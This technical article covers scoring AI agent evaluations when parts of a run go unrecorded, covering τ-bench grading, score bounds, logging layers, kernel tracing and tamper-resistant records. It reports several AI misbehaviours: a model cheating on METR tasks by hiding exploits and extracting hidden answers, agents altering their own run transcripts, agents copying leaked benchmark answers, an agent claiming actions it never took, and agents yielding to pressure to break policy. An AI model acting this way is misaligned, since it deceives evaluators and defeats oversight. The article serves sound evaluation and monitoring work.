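# Scoring AI Agent Capability Evaluations When Some Steps Go Unseen

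## What an evaluator sees of an agent's run, and what goes missing

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. At each step it takes an action, for example searching a database, editing a file or sending a message, then reads the result and picks its next action. A capability evaluation gives the agent a set of tasks and scores each attempt. One attempt may run to thousands of actions, and the people who report the score have seldom seen all of them. Some actions leave no record, some records stay with the company that serves the model, and some attempts end before anything checks them.

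Evaluating a model as an agent requires a scaffold and a harness. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control loop around the model. Without it, the model only produces text. The harness runs the agent on the tasks, records what happens and calls the grader, which is the code, model or person that turns an attempt into a score. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinctions but warn that they blur in practice, because benchmarks often ship with their own scaffolding and model providers build tool calling into their interfaces.

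A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Its trajectory is everything that happened, and its log is the part that was recorded. Keeping these terms separate helps because a log contains only what the harness captures. Many authors treat them as synonyms. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for example, defines a transcript, trace or trajectory as the complete record of a trial. An unseen step is an action or effect in the trajectory that the evaluator has no direct record of.

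### One run on τ-bench Airline

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service test whose airline part several later audits have examined in detail. The airline part has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets a written airline policy and 13 tools, six of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer, using a brief the agent never sees. The customer typically wants to book, change or cancel something, and the policy may not allow it. In one task, the customer asks to change a basic economy ticket, and the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead.

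Yao and colleagues print one successful airline run in full. It is a new booking rather than a change, but it works the same way. A model plays the customer, Mia Li, with instructions to book an economy flight from New York to Seattle on May 20, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m., with three bags. It is also told to pay with two travel certificates if possible and to volunteer no information. The agent asks for her user ID, looks up her profile and searches for direct flights. Both leave too early, so it searches for flights with one stop and offers two. She takes the cheaper, at $255. The agent explains that a reservation can use only one certificate, proposes taking $250 from the larger one and $5 from her card, and waits for her to confirm. Then it calls the booking tool, which returns a reservation number. She has no more requests, so the customer model sends a stop marker, which ends the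 run.

Only now does the grader start. It carries out the task's reference actions on a fresh copy of the data and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. The reference here is a single booking that fixes the flights, the passenger, the split of the payment and the number of bags to charge for. That last item is a trap, because the bag allowance depends on membership tier and cabin, and the booking tool accepts whatever number the agent enters. Some tasks also list facts that the agent's messages must contain. The reward is the product of the two tests,

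r = r_action × r_output,

where each factor is 0 or 1, so one failure sinks the run. The benchmark's successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), keeps this pair of tests for its airline tasks, as *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes them.

This is an outcome check, which looks only at the final answer or the final state of the environment. A process check examines how the agent got there. The airline grader would have given Mia Li's run the same reward even if the agent had booked without waiting for her to agree, which the policy forbids, and Yao and colleagues concede that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a good run. The two kinds of check can give very different results. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) examined 456 released runs from the telecom part of τ²-bench, of which 231 failed the benchmark's own check.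 Adding a program that tests the logs against the written policy raised the number of runs flagged by at least one check to 391.

The reference can be wrong too. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks: nine where the reference contradicts the policy, eight with ambiguous instructions, and eight with database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the share of tasks solved on all five attempts, averaged across 13 agents, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Which tasks count as faulty is partly a matter of judgement (a separate review at Amazon agreed with theirs on 41 of the 50). Newer versions of the benchmark correct some of these faults. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training methods that uses τ²-bench, reports more than 75 task fixes for airline and retail in the release it used.

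### What there is to record

The booking offers something to record at seven points.

| Point in the run | What a harness could record | In Mia Li's booking |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | System prompt, policy, tool descriptions, scaffold settings | Airline policy and tools for the agent; a separate brief for the customer |
| Reasoning | Text the model produces before it acts | Absent from the printed log |
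| Tool calls | Name and arguments of each call | Four calls, one of which writes to the database |
| Tool results | Whatever each tool returned, errors included | A profile, two lists of flights, the new reservation |
| Changes to the environment | Its state before and after each action | One new reservation |
| Effects outside the environment | Messages, payments or files that reach other systems | None, since the airline is a simulation |
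| Grading | The grader's input, its rule and its verdict | Final database, reference booking, reward of 1 |

For the first row, Kirgis and colleagues note that working out exactly what the agent read at the start can take some effort, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider each contribute part of it. They also want every log to include the last row, because a language model grader may give different verdicts on the same run and a matching rule may be brittle.

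The middle rows can differ from one another. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for security tests, makes the same point about replies in general and records effects on the system in the same sequence as messages and tool calls. As part of its experiment, *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) gives two versions of an LLM judge (a language model that grades runs) logs of the same run that hardly overlap. One version gets the agent's reasoning and the code it ran. The other gets neither, and works from what was on each screen, what changed between screens, and what the files held beforehand.

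### Why steps go unseen

Some steps are never recorded, because a harness logs the calls that pass through it but not the further changes those calls can trigger. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) deals with this problem in enterprise software, where creating a record or changing its owner may alter other fields that the harness does not watch. The system has a language model read the finished log for signs of such a change, such as a later action that the policy check blocked or that the agent had to correct. The result is explicitly an unverified hypothesis. τ-bench Airline almost entirely avoids the problem because every database tool is a short Python function with a fixed effect and the grader can read the whole database, but few real systems are like that.

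Other steps are logged, but in too little detail. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World*, one recorded step is one decision by the agent, together with the screen, the reasoning and the code that it ran. Suppose the airline agent could write scripts, and wrote one that cancels fifty reservations in a loop. The log would gain a single step. An evaluator could read the script and learn what the agent attempted, but whether they could tell that the thirty-first cancellation went through would depend on what the script printed. Logs can also omit details that nobody building the harness thought of. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a booking log that contains the call to the airline's system but doesn't show whether the traveller ever saw the final fare. The same paper argues that keeping everything is not an obvious solution, because full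 logs expose private records and credentials to people who don't need them.

With a commercial model, much of the trajectory happens on the provider's machines. The provider may return a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. If it runs a tool such as web search on its own servers, the harness may receive an answer without the queries and pages that led to it. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) assumes no access to the model's parameters or internal states and uses only emitted text, executed actions and the environment's responses. An evaluator may not even know which model ran. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, put 21,730 runs through a shared harness they built, called HAL, and found that some providers change a model's weights without notice while keeping its name. Unlike a step that nobody recorded, these hidden details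 may be on record, and an evaluator with enough standing could ask for them.

Evidence from a run can also be lost. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, reports 1,991 runs, of which 1,911 have an ordinary score and 24 have none. The other 56 score 0 because there was nothing to grade. Either the agent had saved no answer, submission or trained model, or the work vanished when the run ended. An agent that saved nothing arguably failed the task, but one whose finished work disappeared with its container may have succeeded. Time limits create a similar ambiguity, since a run that stops at the limit has no further steps to see, but a log that stops early may belong to a run that continued.

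Delegation also moves steps out of view. Kirgis and colleagues mention sub-agents and concurrent branches among the forms an agent's loop can take. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) therefore defines a trajectory to include, for every step, which agent acted and what that agent held in its private memory. If a harness logs only the lead agent, an hour of delegated work appears as one message out and one message back. Work can also leave the test environment. A mild example is the τ-bench tool that transfers the customer to a human. The call returns a line confirming the transfer, and the simulation doesn't include whatever the human would have done next. Work that leaves the environment matters more in a security test, where *AgentCanary* calls for verifying, among other things, whether sensitive data left the controlled environment.

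Finally, a run can finish with its steps logged and never reach the grader. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found this in HAL's own airline results. τ-bench computes the reward only when the customer model sends its stop marker or the agent calls a tool that ends the run, such as the transfer to a human. HAL ran the same models under two scaffolds. Tool-Calling, written for the benchmark, ends conversations the way the benchmark expects. The Generalist, a general-purpose scaffold, runs its own loop, sends the customer one closing message and exits. The customer model usually does not reply with the marker, so τ-bench never compares the databases and the harness stores a zero. Tool-Calling reached the grader in 98% of its runs, and the Generalist in 51%.

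Liu graded the missing half offline under the benchmark's own rule, for the 41 tasks whose reference reads or changes the database. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and a 13-point deficit against Tool-Calling became a tie. Most of that gain is weaker evidence of skill than it appears, because it comes from tasks where the reference only reads the database, which an agent passes by leaving the data unchanged. The runs that were already graded were scored just as leniently. On tasks that require a change, accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33. This rise comes from 23 runs in which the agent's own calls include the required change, so at least these are solved tasks that the leaderboard had counted as failures. HAL's maintainers reproduced the finding and now mark the Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound.

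A grader can also run without producing a usable result. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test of web-browsing agents, a language model grades the answers, and if its output lacks a readable yes or no, the benchmark counts the answer as incorrect. But the paper asks for separate counts of scored, unscored and failed samples, so readers can tell how often something went wrong.

### Two kinds of partial observability

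"Partially observable" already has a different, settled meaning in the study of agents. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting on incomplete information, the agent cannot see the state of the world. Each action changes the state and returns an observation, and the agent must choose its next action based on the observations so far. The airline task fits this model because the agent learns about the database only through tool results and about the customer's wishes only through conversation. *τ²-Bench* uses a two-player version in which the agent and the customer each have their own tools and observations.

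An evaluator scores a run after it has ended, using a log that holds only part of it. Huang writes s_t for the text that the agent has produced and received by step t, and Log(τ) for what the evaluator gets when the run τ is complete. The evaluator may have task records that the agent never saw, such as the reference booking, and still lack some of the text on which the agent acted. Huang shows that the evaluator can answer every question of the form "did each action fit what the agent knew at the time?" if s_t and the proposed action can be reconstructed from the log at every step. Otherwise, the result does not guarantee that the evaluator can answer them all.

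One of the telecom runs shows how an agent's limited view can be confused with a gap in the evaluator's log. The agent reads that the contract on a phone line has ended but restores the line anyway, against the policy, and the benchmark scores the run as a success. If the agent had never looked up the contract, its limited view would explain the mistake. If it had looked up the contract but the harness had dropped the result, the log would look much the same, and an evaluator could not tell whether the agent had carelessly skipped the check or ignored what it read. Coping with a limited view is part of what the task tests, so an agent can fairly lose marks for doing it badly. But a zero given because of a gap in the log, like those in the Generalist's ungraded runs, penalizes the agent for something the evaluator did not see.

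## Deciding which unseen steps can change the score

A gap in a log matters only if something that could have happened in it would change the score. To judge this, an evaluator has to know what the score is meant to show, because the same missing message can be decisive for one claim and irrelevant to another.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

The narrowest claim is that the agent reached the result. In τ-bench Airline, checking this requires only the final database and, for some tasks, the agent's messages to the customer. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on widening the coverage of agent benchmarks, points out that many trajectories are therefore correct, as long as they end in the target state. An agent can search in any order, or make mistakes and undo them, without affecting its score.

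People often take a good score to mean that the agent also reached the result by permitted means. Checking this requires the rules and a record of every step they govern, including what the agent had read when it acted. τ-bench can check individual actions and messages, but according to *A Matter of TASTE*, the main reward leaves these checks out for most tasks. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents that build their own user interfaces, reports that ToolSandbox checks for milestones along the way and for forbidden events, while AppWorld tests the final state for unintended changes as well as task completion.

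A score may also serve as evidence of a general skill that would carry over to other tasks of the same kind. This requires many tasks, repeated attempts, and some reason to think that the successes came from the skill and the failures from its absence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a serious problem with the last requirement when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests (nine models, 71 tasks, ten attempts at each). In about 30% of one model's attempts, the transcript was about 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model typically entered these messages through the tool for submitting answers.

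The grader correctly counted these attempts as failures, but they are not evidence that the model lacked the skill. The institute concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve tasks it had not attempted. Several other models started work, then stopped and declared the task impossible or asked for help. Those cases are harder to interpret, since a model may give up because it has run out of ideas. The review was also fairly rough, because its automated scans covered only some of the transcripts and checked one message at a time, and it did not test which problems a different prompt would have fixed.

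Successes can mislead too. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search the logs from their leaderboard, HAL. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, they found eight cases in which an agent came across the reference answer in a paper or in a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. An agent that copies such an answer reaches the result without doing the research. Kapoor and colleagues also dropped a scaffold from their airline results because its prompt contained examples from the benchmark. No check of the final database could have revealed this.

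To support the last claim, that the agent did nothing harmful along the way, evaluators need to see every route by which it could do harm, in failed runs as well as successful ones. Kapoor and colleagues note that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details while attempting the task.

### When the evidence fixes the score

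Write τ for the full trajectory of a run, f(τ) for the score that the trajectory deserves under the claim in question, and h(τ) for what the evaluator sees, which includes the log and any other evidence, such as the final database. Suppose the evaluator observes o. The trajectories compatible with that observation are

C(o) = {τ′ : h(τ′) = o}.

The score is determined if f has the same value for every trajectory in C(o). Otherwise, the evaluator has only bounds, a lowest and a highest possible score:

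L(o) = min f(τ′) and U(o) = max f(τ′), for τ′ in C(o).

The trajectory that occurred is always in C(o), so the true score cannot lie outside these bounds. For a pass-or-fail score, the bounds are both 1, both 0, or 0 and 1, in which case the evidence does not determine the score. Further evidence can only remove trajectories from C(o), so it can narrow the bounds but never widen them.

In practice, evaluators look for two trajectories that fit everything observed, one that passes and one that fails, instead of listing every trajectory. Finding such a pair shows that the observations don't determine the score. If evaluators find none, they still need a reason to believe that none exists, which has to come from knowledge of the environment, such as the fact that τ-bench's tools change the database in fixed and known ways. If they wrongly assume that the agent had no other route to the data,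 their bounds on the score will be too narrow and may exclude the true score.

This is a weaker requirement than Huang's condition, under which the evaluator can reconstruct what the agent had read at every step. Computing a single score may take far less information than that, and even less than the scoring rule mentions. The airline reward, for example, is the product of two tests, one of the database and one of what the agent told the customer. If the database is wrong, the reward is 0 whatever the agent said, so the evaluator can score the run even if every message is lost. If the database is right and the task requires the agent to report certain facts, the reward could be 0 or 1, and the evaluator needs the messages to determine which.

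The table covers a booking like Mia Li's in which the agent did everything correctly and the task requires no particular facts in the agent's messages. In each row, the evaluator has everything except the item in the first column. The other columns give the scores that remain possible for an outcome claim and for one rule about permitted means.

| What the evaluator lacks | The final database matches the reference | The customer agreed before every booking |
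|---|---|---|
| Results of the flight searches | 1 | 1 |
| The customer's reply just before the booking | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| The final database, with every call on record | 1 | 1 |
| The final database and an unknown stretch of the log | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

Losing the customer's reply doesn't affect the outcome claim, but it leaves the other claim open, because the customer might have said yes, said no or asked a question. If the final database is lost but the log contains every call, the evaluator can rebuild the database by repeating the calls on a fresh copy of the data. Liu graded HAL's unfinished airline runs in much the same way. If an unknown stretch of the log is missing too, the evaluator can't rule out that the agent cancelled the booking again or made another booking that nobody asked for.

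Often only one of the two claims is true, even when the log is complete. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models four times on each τ-bench task and had GPT-5 read the transcripts. They counted a success only if the agent had also followed the policy, described the policy and the data correctly, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. On the airline tasks, these extra requirements lowered GPT-5's success rate from 0.60 to 0.44, Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 0.48 to 0.30 and Mistral-Large-3's from 0.40 to 0.09. On the retail tasks, Mistral led Kimi by 0.68 to 0.61 without the extra requirements but trailed by 0.16 to 0.27 with them.

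Some of the lost successes involve no forbidden action, because the stricter rule treats a misquoted price as severely as an unauthorized refund. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline successes that the judge rejected and agreed with the judge on 94% to 95% of them. This is good evidence for the violations the judge reported, but the check could not reveal violations the judge missed.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes one τ²-bench airline run in which the agent cancelled two duplicate reservations and recorded the refunds. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the database was correct, but a program that compares logs with written specifications found several breaches of procedure.

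### Proving that something did not happen

A single log line recording an unauthorized refund proves that the agent broke the policy, however much of the log is missing. Every trajectory compatible with that line contains the refund, so both bounds are 0. Proving that the agent never made such a refund is much harder, because the evaluator has to rule it out at every point in the run. If a gap could contain one, at least one compatible trajectory does, so the lower bound stays at 0. The same reasoning applies to the claim that an agent did nothing harmful. An incomplete log can refute either claim, but it can confirm one only if nothing in the gaps could have made it false.

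The record only needs to cover every way the act could occur. If only one tool can issue refunds, a full list of calls to that tool is enough, even if the harness lost the conversation. Comparing the environment before and after a run can also rule out lasting changes that nobody requested, as AppWorld's tests do within its own apps. This comparison will miss a change that the agent later reversed or an email that has already left the system.

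Gaps in a log can also count against an agent. The airline policy requires the customer's agreement before a booking. If a grader finds no agreement in an incomplete log and records a violation, it may be wrong, because the customer may have agreed in a step that is missing from the log.

Even a line that is present in the log is evidence only of what it records. In the airline runs that Cao and colleagues examined, GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer confirmed it, then never made the tool call. Similarly, a log of an agent opening a page of benchmark answers proves only that the agent could have copied one. In one example from HAL, an agent found the answer to its task on Hugging Face and carried on without using it.

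Counts of bad behavior from log searches are usually minimums for the same reason. HAL's count of eight cases would be too low if the language model had overlooked a case or the harness had failed to log one. For rare and serious acts, such as a coding agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues recommend designing the search to miss as few cases as possible and accepting some false alarms, because a person can quickly check each reported case.

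### Whether it is enough to grade the outcome

Kirgis and colleagues argue that any credible evaluation of agents requires log analysis, because a pass or a fail cannot support the conclusions people draw from it. They describe three kinds of threat. Threats to internal validity make the score misstate the capability it should measure. Coding agents have inflated their scores by finding a bug's fix in the later history of the code, while strict tolerances on numerical answers in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, led to a 17% underestimate for one model. Threats to external validity keep measured capability from carrying over to real use. The paper cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. In the third kind, which concerns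 safety, a good score hides costly or dangerous acts.

Their advice consists of four principles. First, the evaluator decides which kind of threat to investigate, because that determines the burden of proof. Second, the evaluator confirms that the log contains the parts needed to answer the question. Without an agent's full instructions, for example, nobody can tell whether it cheated. Third, the evaluator writes a rubric, a plain-language procedure for labeling logs, and compares its labels with those of human readers, preferably on logs not used to write it. Fourth, the evaluator relates the labels to the outcomes, starting with how common the behavior is among passes and among failures, because cheating that occurs almost entirely in failed runs does little to inflate a score.

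Their audit of τ-bench Airline illustrates these principles. They developed a rubric from tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and that stronger agents failed relatively more often. Two language models applied the rubric to failed runs, then the researchers checked each task by hand. They identified the 25 faulty tasks whose removal nearly doubled the average pass^5, the chance that five attempts at a task all succeed.

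The doubling does not by itself show that the benchmark was at fault. If the 25 sound tasks average 40.0% and all 50 average 20.8%, the faulty ones average just 1.6%. Removing half of a test that agents almost never pass will nearly double the average, whatever the reason they failed. The stronger evidence comes from individual tasks, such as one where the reference cancels a ticket that the policy says the agent must not cancel. The rubric was not applied to successful runs, so it could not reveal faults that let a bad run pass. The 40.0% average describes only the 25 tasks that remain. If the other 25 were repaired, the same agents could average anywhere from 20% to 70% on the full set, depending on how they handled the repaired tasks.

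A further experiment looked at external validity using 13 of the sound tasks, in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The headline score does not show this difference, which would matter to an airline choosing between the two models.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that better benchmark design would make reading logs unnecessary. They reply that even careful designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. This seems right, and their own case supports it, since low scores were a sign of the faulty airline tasks but only the logs showed what was wrong with them. The objection has some force once a fault is known, because it is better to repair the task than to have every later evaluator find the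 same fault again.

Another objection is that outcomes are what matter in the real world, so a win by an unexpected route is still a win. The reply is that a benchmark has to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and an agent that succeeds through a quirk of the test may fail after a small change. This reply is convincing for claims about skill, but the objection is correct for claims about the outcome alone, because in a closed environment like τ-bench's the final state may determine the score completely. Yao and colleagues designed their tasks to have only one possible final database so that a quick comparison could replace noisy human judgments. A benchmark can also catch some harms without interpreting the agent's route by examining more of the final state, since a harm such as charging the wrong credit card is itself an outcome.

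The most serious objection is that nobody can read thousands of long logs, so the work falls to language models, whose errors enter the results. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behavior in a log is easier than acting coherently for thousands of steps, and that reading a few logs closely is more useful than additional runs. In their validation, GPT-5 flagged 35 airline tasks as faulty, and manual review confirmed 23 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, and the review confirmed 24. The models missed very little, but relying on GPT-5 alone would have removed 12 sound tasks from the benchmark, so the models are useful for choosing which logs people should read but are a poor substitute for human review.

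On balance, scorers can judge a claim about an outcome without logs if the final state settles it. They need logs to check whether an agent used only permitted means when the rules concern steps that leave no mark on that state. Claims about general skill or the absence of harm usually require logs too, though logs are often not enough to establish them.

### One set of runs, three time horizons

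Even with a complete log, the result depends on which f the evaluator chooses. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. The suite measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

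The estimate depends on what METR does with those runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model on the same tasks. The confidence intervals do not capture this spread, because each is calculated as if its scoring rule were correct. The interval for the standard rule ends at 40 hours, far below the figure from counting cheating as success.

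Each treatment suits a different claim. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model got a passing result by any means, while counting it as failure measures whether the model did so within the rules, which is a sensible default for a test of software work. Neither shows whether the model has the skill, since a model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to solve it honestly. As a measure of skill, a run with cheating could be worth 0 or 1, so the first and last rows are rough bounds. Undetected cheating would still count as success under every rule, so even 11.3 hours may be too high.

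Discarding the runs is fair only if the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the interval stretches to 11,400 hours. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how much the model cheats.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and says the highest is well beyond the range in which its tasks are reliable. Based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, it still judged that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

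## Building a record and testing it before scoring

METR could compare three ways of scoring GPT-5.6 Sol only because it could tell from the record which runs contained cheating. Every scoring rule relies on such a record, and usually only the harness writes one. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that one harness, SWE-agent, left some tool calls out of its record. SWE-agent, a widely used program that runs a model on coding tasks and logs the result, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several in one reply, or one with an argument that SWE-agent does not accept, the program rejects the reply, asks for a single valid call, and saves neither the rejected reply nor its own request. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made. The records looked complete, and Dai and colleagues noticed the missing calls only because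 they had kept another record outside the harness.

Of the 365 unaltered records in their sample, which came from five harnesses, only 33 had faults that would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. But an evaluator can't tell from a log alone whether it has such faults. The remedy is to choose which layers of the run to record, link their events, mark who wrote each line, store the record where the agent cannot write, and test it before scoring anything.

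### Choosing the layers

How much to record depends on the claim. A claim about the outcome may need only the last layer in the table, while a claim that the agent did no harm may need all five.

| Layer | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | What the harness sent to the model and what came back | Hidden reasoning, tools that the provider runs, and the last tool result, which never goes back to the model |
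| Tool calls and results | What the agent asked for and what the tool returned | What a script did inside a single call; replies that the harness discarded |
| Operating-system events | Processes started, files opened or changed, connections made | The reason for an action; work inside a program's memory; effects on other machines |
| Network traffic | Which outside services the run contacted, when, and how much data passed | Encrypted content, unless the recorder copies it before encryption; what the other side did with it |
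| Snapshots of state | Lasting differences between two moments | The order and cause of changes; anything undone between snapshots |

The best place to record model calls is a logging proxy, a separate program that passes each request to the model and keeps a copy. Because each request usually contains the conversation so far, the copies also show what the agent had read when it acted. The record should also include the grader's input and verdict, the version of every component, and the reason each run stopped.

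### Tracing at the operating-system level

A tool log shows a script as a single step, however much the script does. The operating system handles every file and process separately, so a tracer at that level can list each file the script opened or changed and each program it started.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tracer, built on eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel when a chosen event occurs. The tracer requires no changes to the agent. It copies the text that passes between agent and model, just before encryption on the way out and just after decryption on the way back, while also collecting process, file and network events from the kernel. It then links these events to the model's replies using three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply,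 and whether a file name, address or command in the reply reappears in the action. On three coding tasks, the tracer slowed the agent by 2.9% on average, although Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with it and three without.

Kernel events don't show why an agent acted. Overwriting a file produces the same events whether the agent was following instructions or had misread them, so any explanation has to come from the model's text. AgentSight sends the combined trace to a second language model for interpretation. An evaluator who does the same should keep that interpretation separate from the events, since it is a judgement about the record and can be wrong.

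The links between events and replies can be wrong too. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, point out that AgentSight loses actions that happen long after the reply and actions by processes that don't descend from the agent. A job that the agent schedules for an hour later has both problems, because the system's own scheduler starts it. Their tracer gives each exchange with the model an identifier, which passes from a process to its children, to the files it writes, and to any process that later opens those files. In two demonstrations, the tracer linked a delayed action to the exchange that caused it. It slowed three coding tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the identifier reaches unrelated processes or fails to reach related ones. Until someone does, such a link gives an evaluator a good lead but is weak evidence by itself.

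*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks processes and files without trying to infer intent, and this tracking added 0.2% to 3.5% to running time in the paper's tests. The tracer records only operations that succeeded, so an agent's failed attempt to write to a forbidden file would not appear. It also links every tracked child process to its parent when the child ends, whether or not any data passed between them. This is a sensible way to catch short-lived helper processes, but the link does not prove that the agent received the child's results.

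It is simpler to run each evaluation in its own disposable container and count every event recorded inside as part of that run. *AgentCanary* does this and links the process, file and network events to the tool call that triggered them. This recording isn't worth the effort for some benchmarks. In τ-bench, for example, a booking changes data in a Python program's memory, which a kernel trace would miss almost entirely. The tool log and a copy of the database are enough to reconstruct nearly everything that happened.

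### Linking events and marking who wrote them

Each exchange with the model needs its own identifier, which must also appear on every event the exchange causes, including the tool call, the result and any processes the call starts. Results can then be matched to their calls even if they arrive late or out of order, and two identical calls can be told apart. A sub-agent needs two identifiers, its own and that of the agent that started it.

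Every program that writes to the record should number its own entries, because the numbers preserve their order even if a clock is wrong. The programs should also take the time from one clock. If two machines' clocks differ by half a second, a tracer that looks for actions within 500 milliseconds of a reply could attach an action to the wrong reply. Timestamps can be corrected afterwards, but not exactly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face during a security test in July, uses reconstructed timestamps that may be slightly off.

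Each line also needs a provenance tag showing whether the agent, the simulated customer, the harness or the grader produced it. Without this tag, the grader's actions can be mistaken for the agent's. The τ-bench environment adds every action it carries out to a list, including the reference actions that the grader runs to compute the reward, and HAL stored the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu compared these lists with the tool calls in the model's output and found grader-written actions in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete reference solution.

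Anyone who used these records to judge how an agent worked, or to train another model, would have credited the agent with the grader's work. Cutting off the end of each list doesn't fully solve the problem. In the Generalist's runs that ended with a transfer to a human, the harness added its closing message after the grader had finished, which left the grader's actions in the middle. Liu assumed in the first audit that these actions came last, so the audit missed 73 runs and needed a published correction. Tagging the grader's actions as they were recorded, or running the grader in a separate copy of the environment, would have made the guesswork unnecessary.

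### Storing the record where the agent cannot write

The agent must have no way to change the record, because METR reports that agents have altered transcripts of their own runs. In practice, a separate program writes the record to storage outside the agent's container, under an account the agent cannot use. Dai and colleagues also confined each of their GPT-5.5 runs to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, so the harness could not reach the model without the proxy recording it. No other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

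Many systems offer less than this. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found no mention of signatures or other protection against later changes in the descriptions of the tracing systems it reviewed. Dai and colleagues had a language model search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework, and it found none. A model from another company agreed on fifteen and gave the sixteenth partial credit. No person checked these verdicts, so they are less certain than the experimental results in the same paper.

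Sealing a log can show that nobody has edited it since it was written, but not that its entries were true in the first place. A common seal is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of a coding tool called aider, then made aider log falsely. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never written. The chain was valid in all 28 runs.

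Careful reading also misses many faults. Dai and colleagues changed one entry in each of 115 records and gave the altered copies and the originals to separate readers. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals as altered. Three people read each copy, and by majority they flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The researchers had deliberately made the changes hard to spot, reworking them until a strong model could not pick them out when given both versions. Clumsier faults would presumably be easier to notice, but the SWE-agent gaps were accidental and just as invisible, which is a good reason to compare the log with something outside it.

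### Testing the record

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives "Can I trust that the evaluation worked as intended?" as a research question that logs can help answer. Evaluators can do most of this work on a small pilot before the main evaluation.

The easiest test is to check that every call has a result. A script can match calls to results by identifier and list any that are unmatched. It can also list runs that lack an ending or a grader's verdict, the fault that caused the Generalist's false zeros. Some results are missing for harmless reasons, such as a tool timing out, but the log should give the reason. SWE-agent's records would pass this test because the program dropped the whole reply, leaving no unmatched call.

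#### Comparing independent layers

Detecting a dropped reply requires comparing call counts from different layers. The harness's log, the proxy's records and the provider's bill should all show the same number of model calls.

HAL's cost column shows why the layers have to be independent. Its tracing library logged some model calls twice, once for a wrapper function and once for the provider's code that the wrapper called. Both entries had the same response and the same number of tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. HAL added the two together. Liu found that the reported cost was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. Checking the column against the provider's bill would have revealed the error, but checking it against the log would not, because in 133 of the runs the reported usage equaled the sum of all logged calls.

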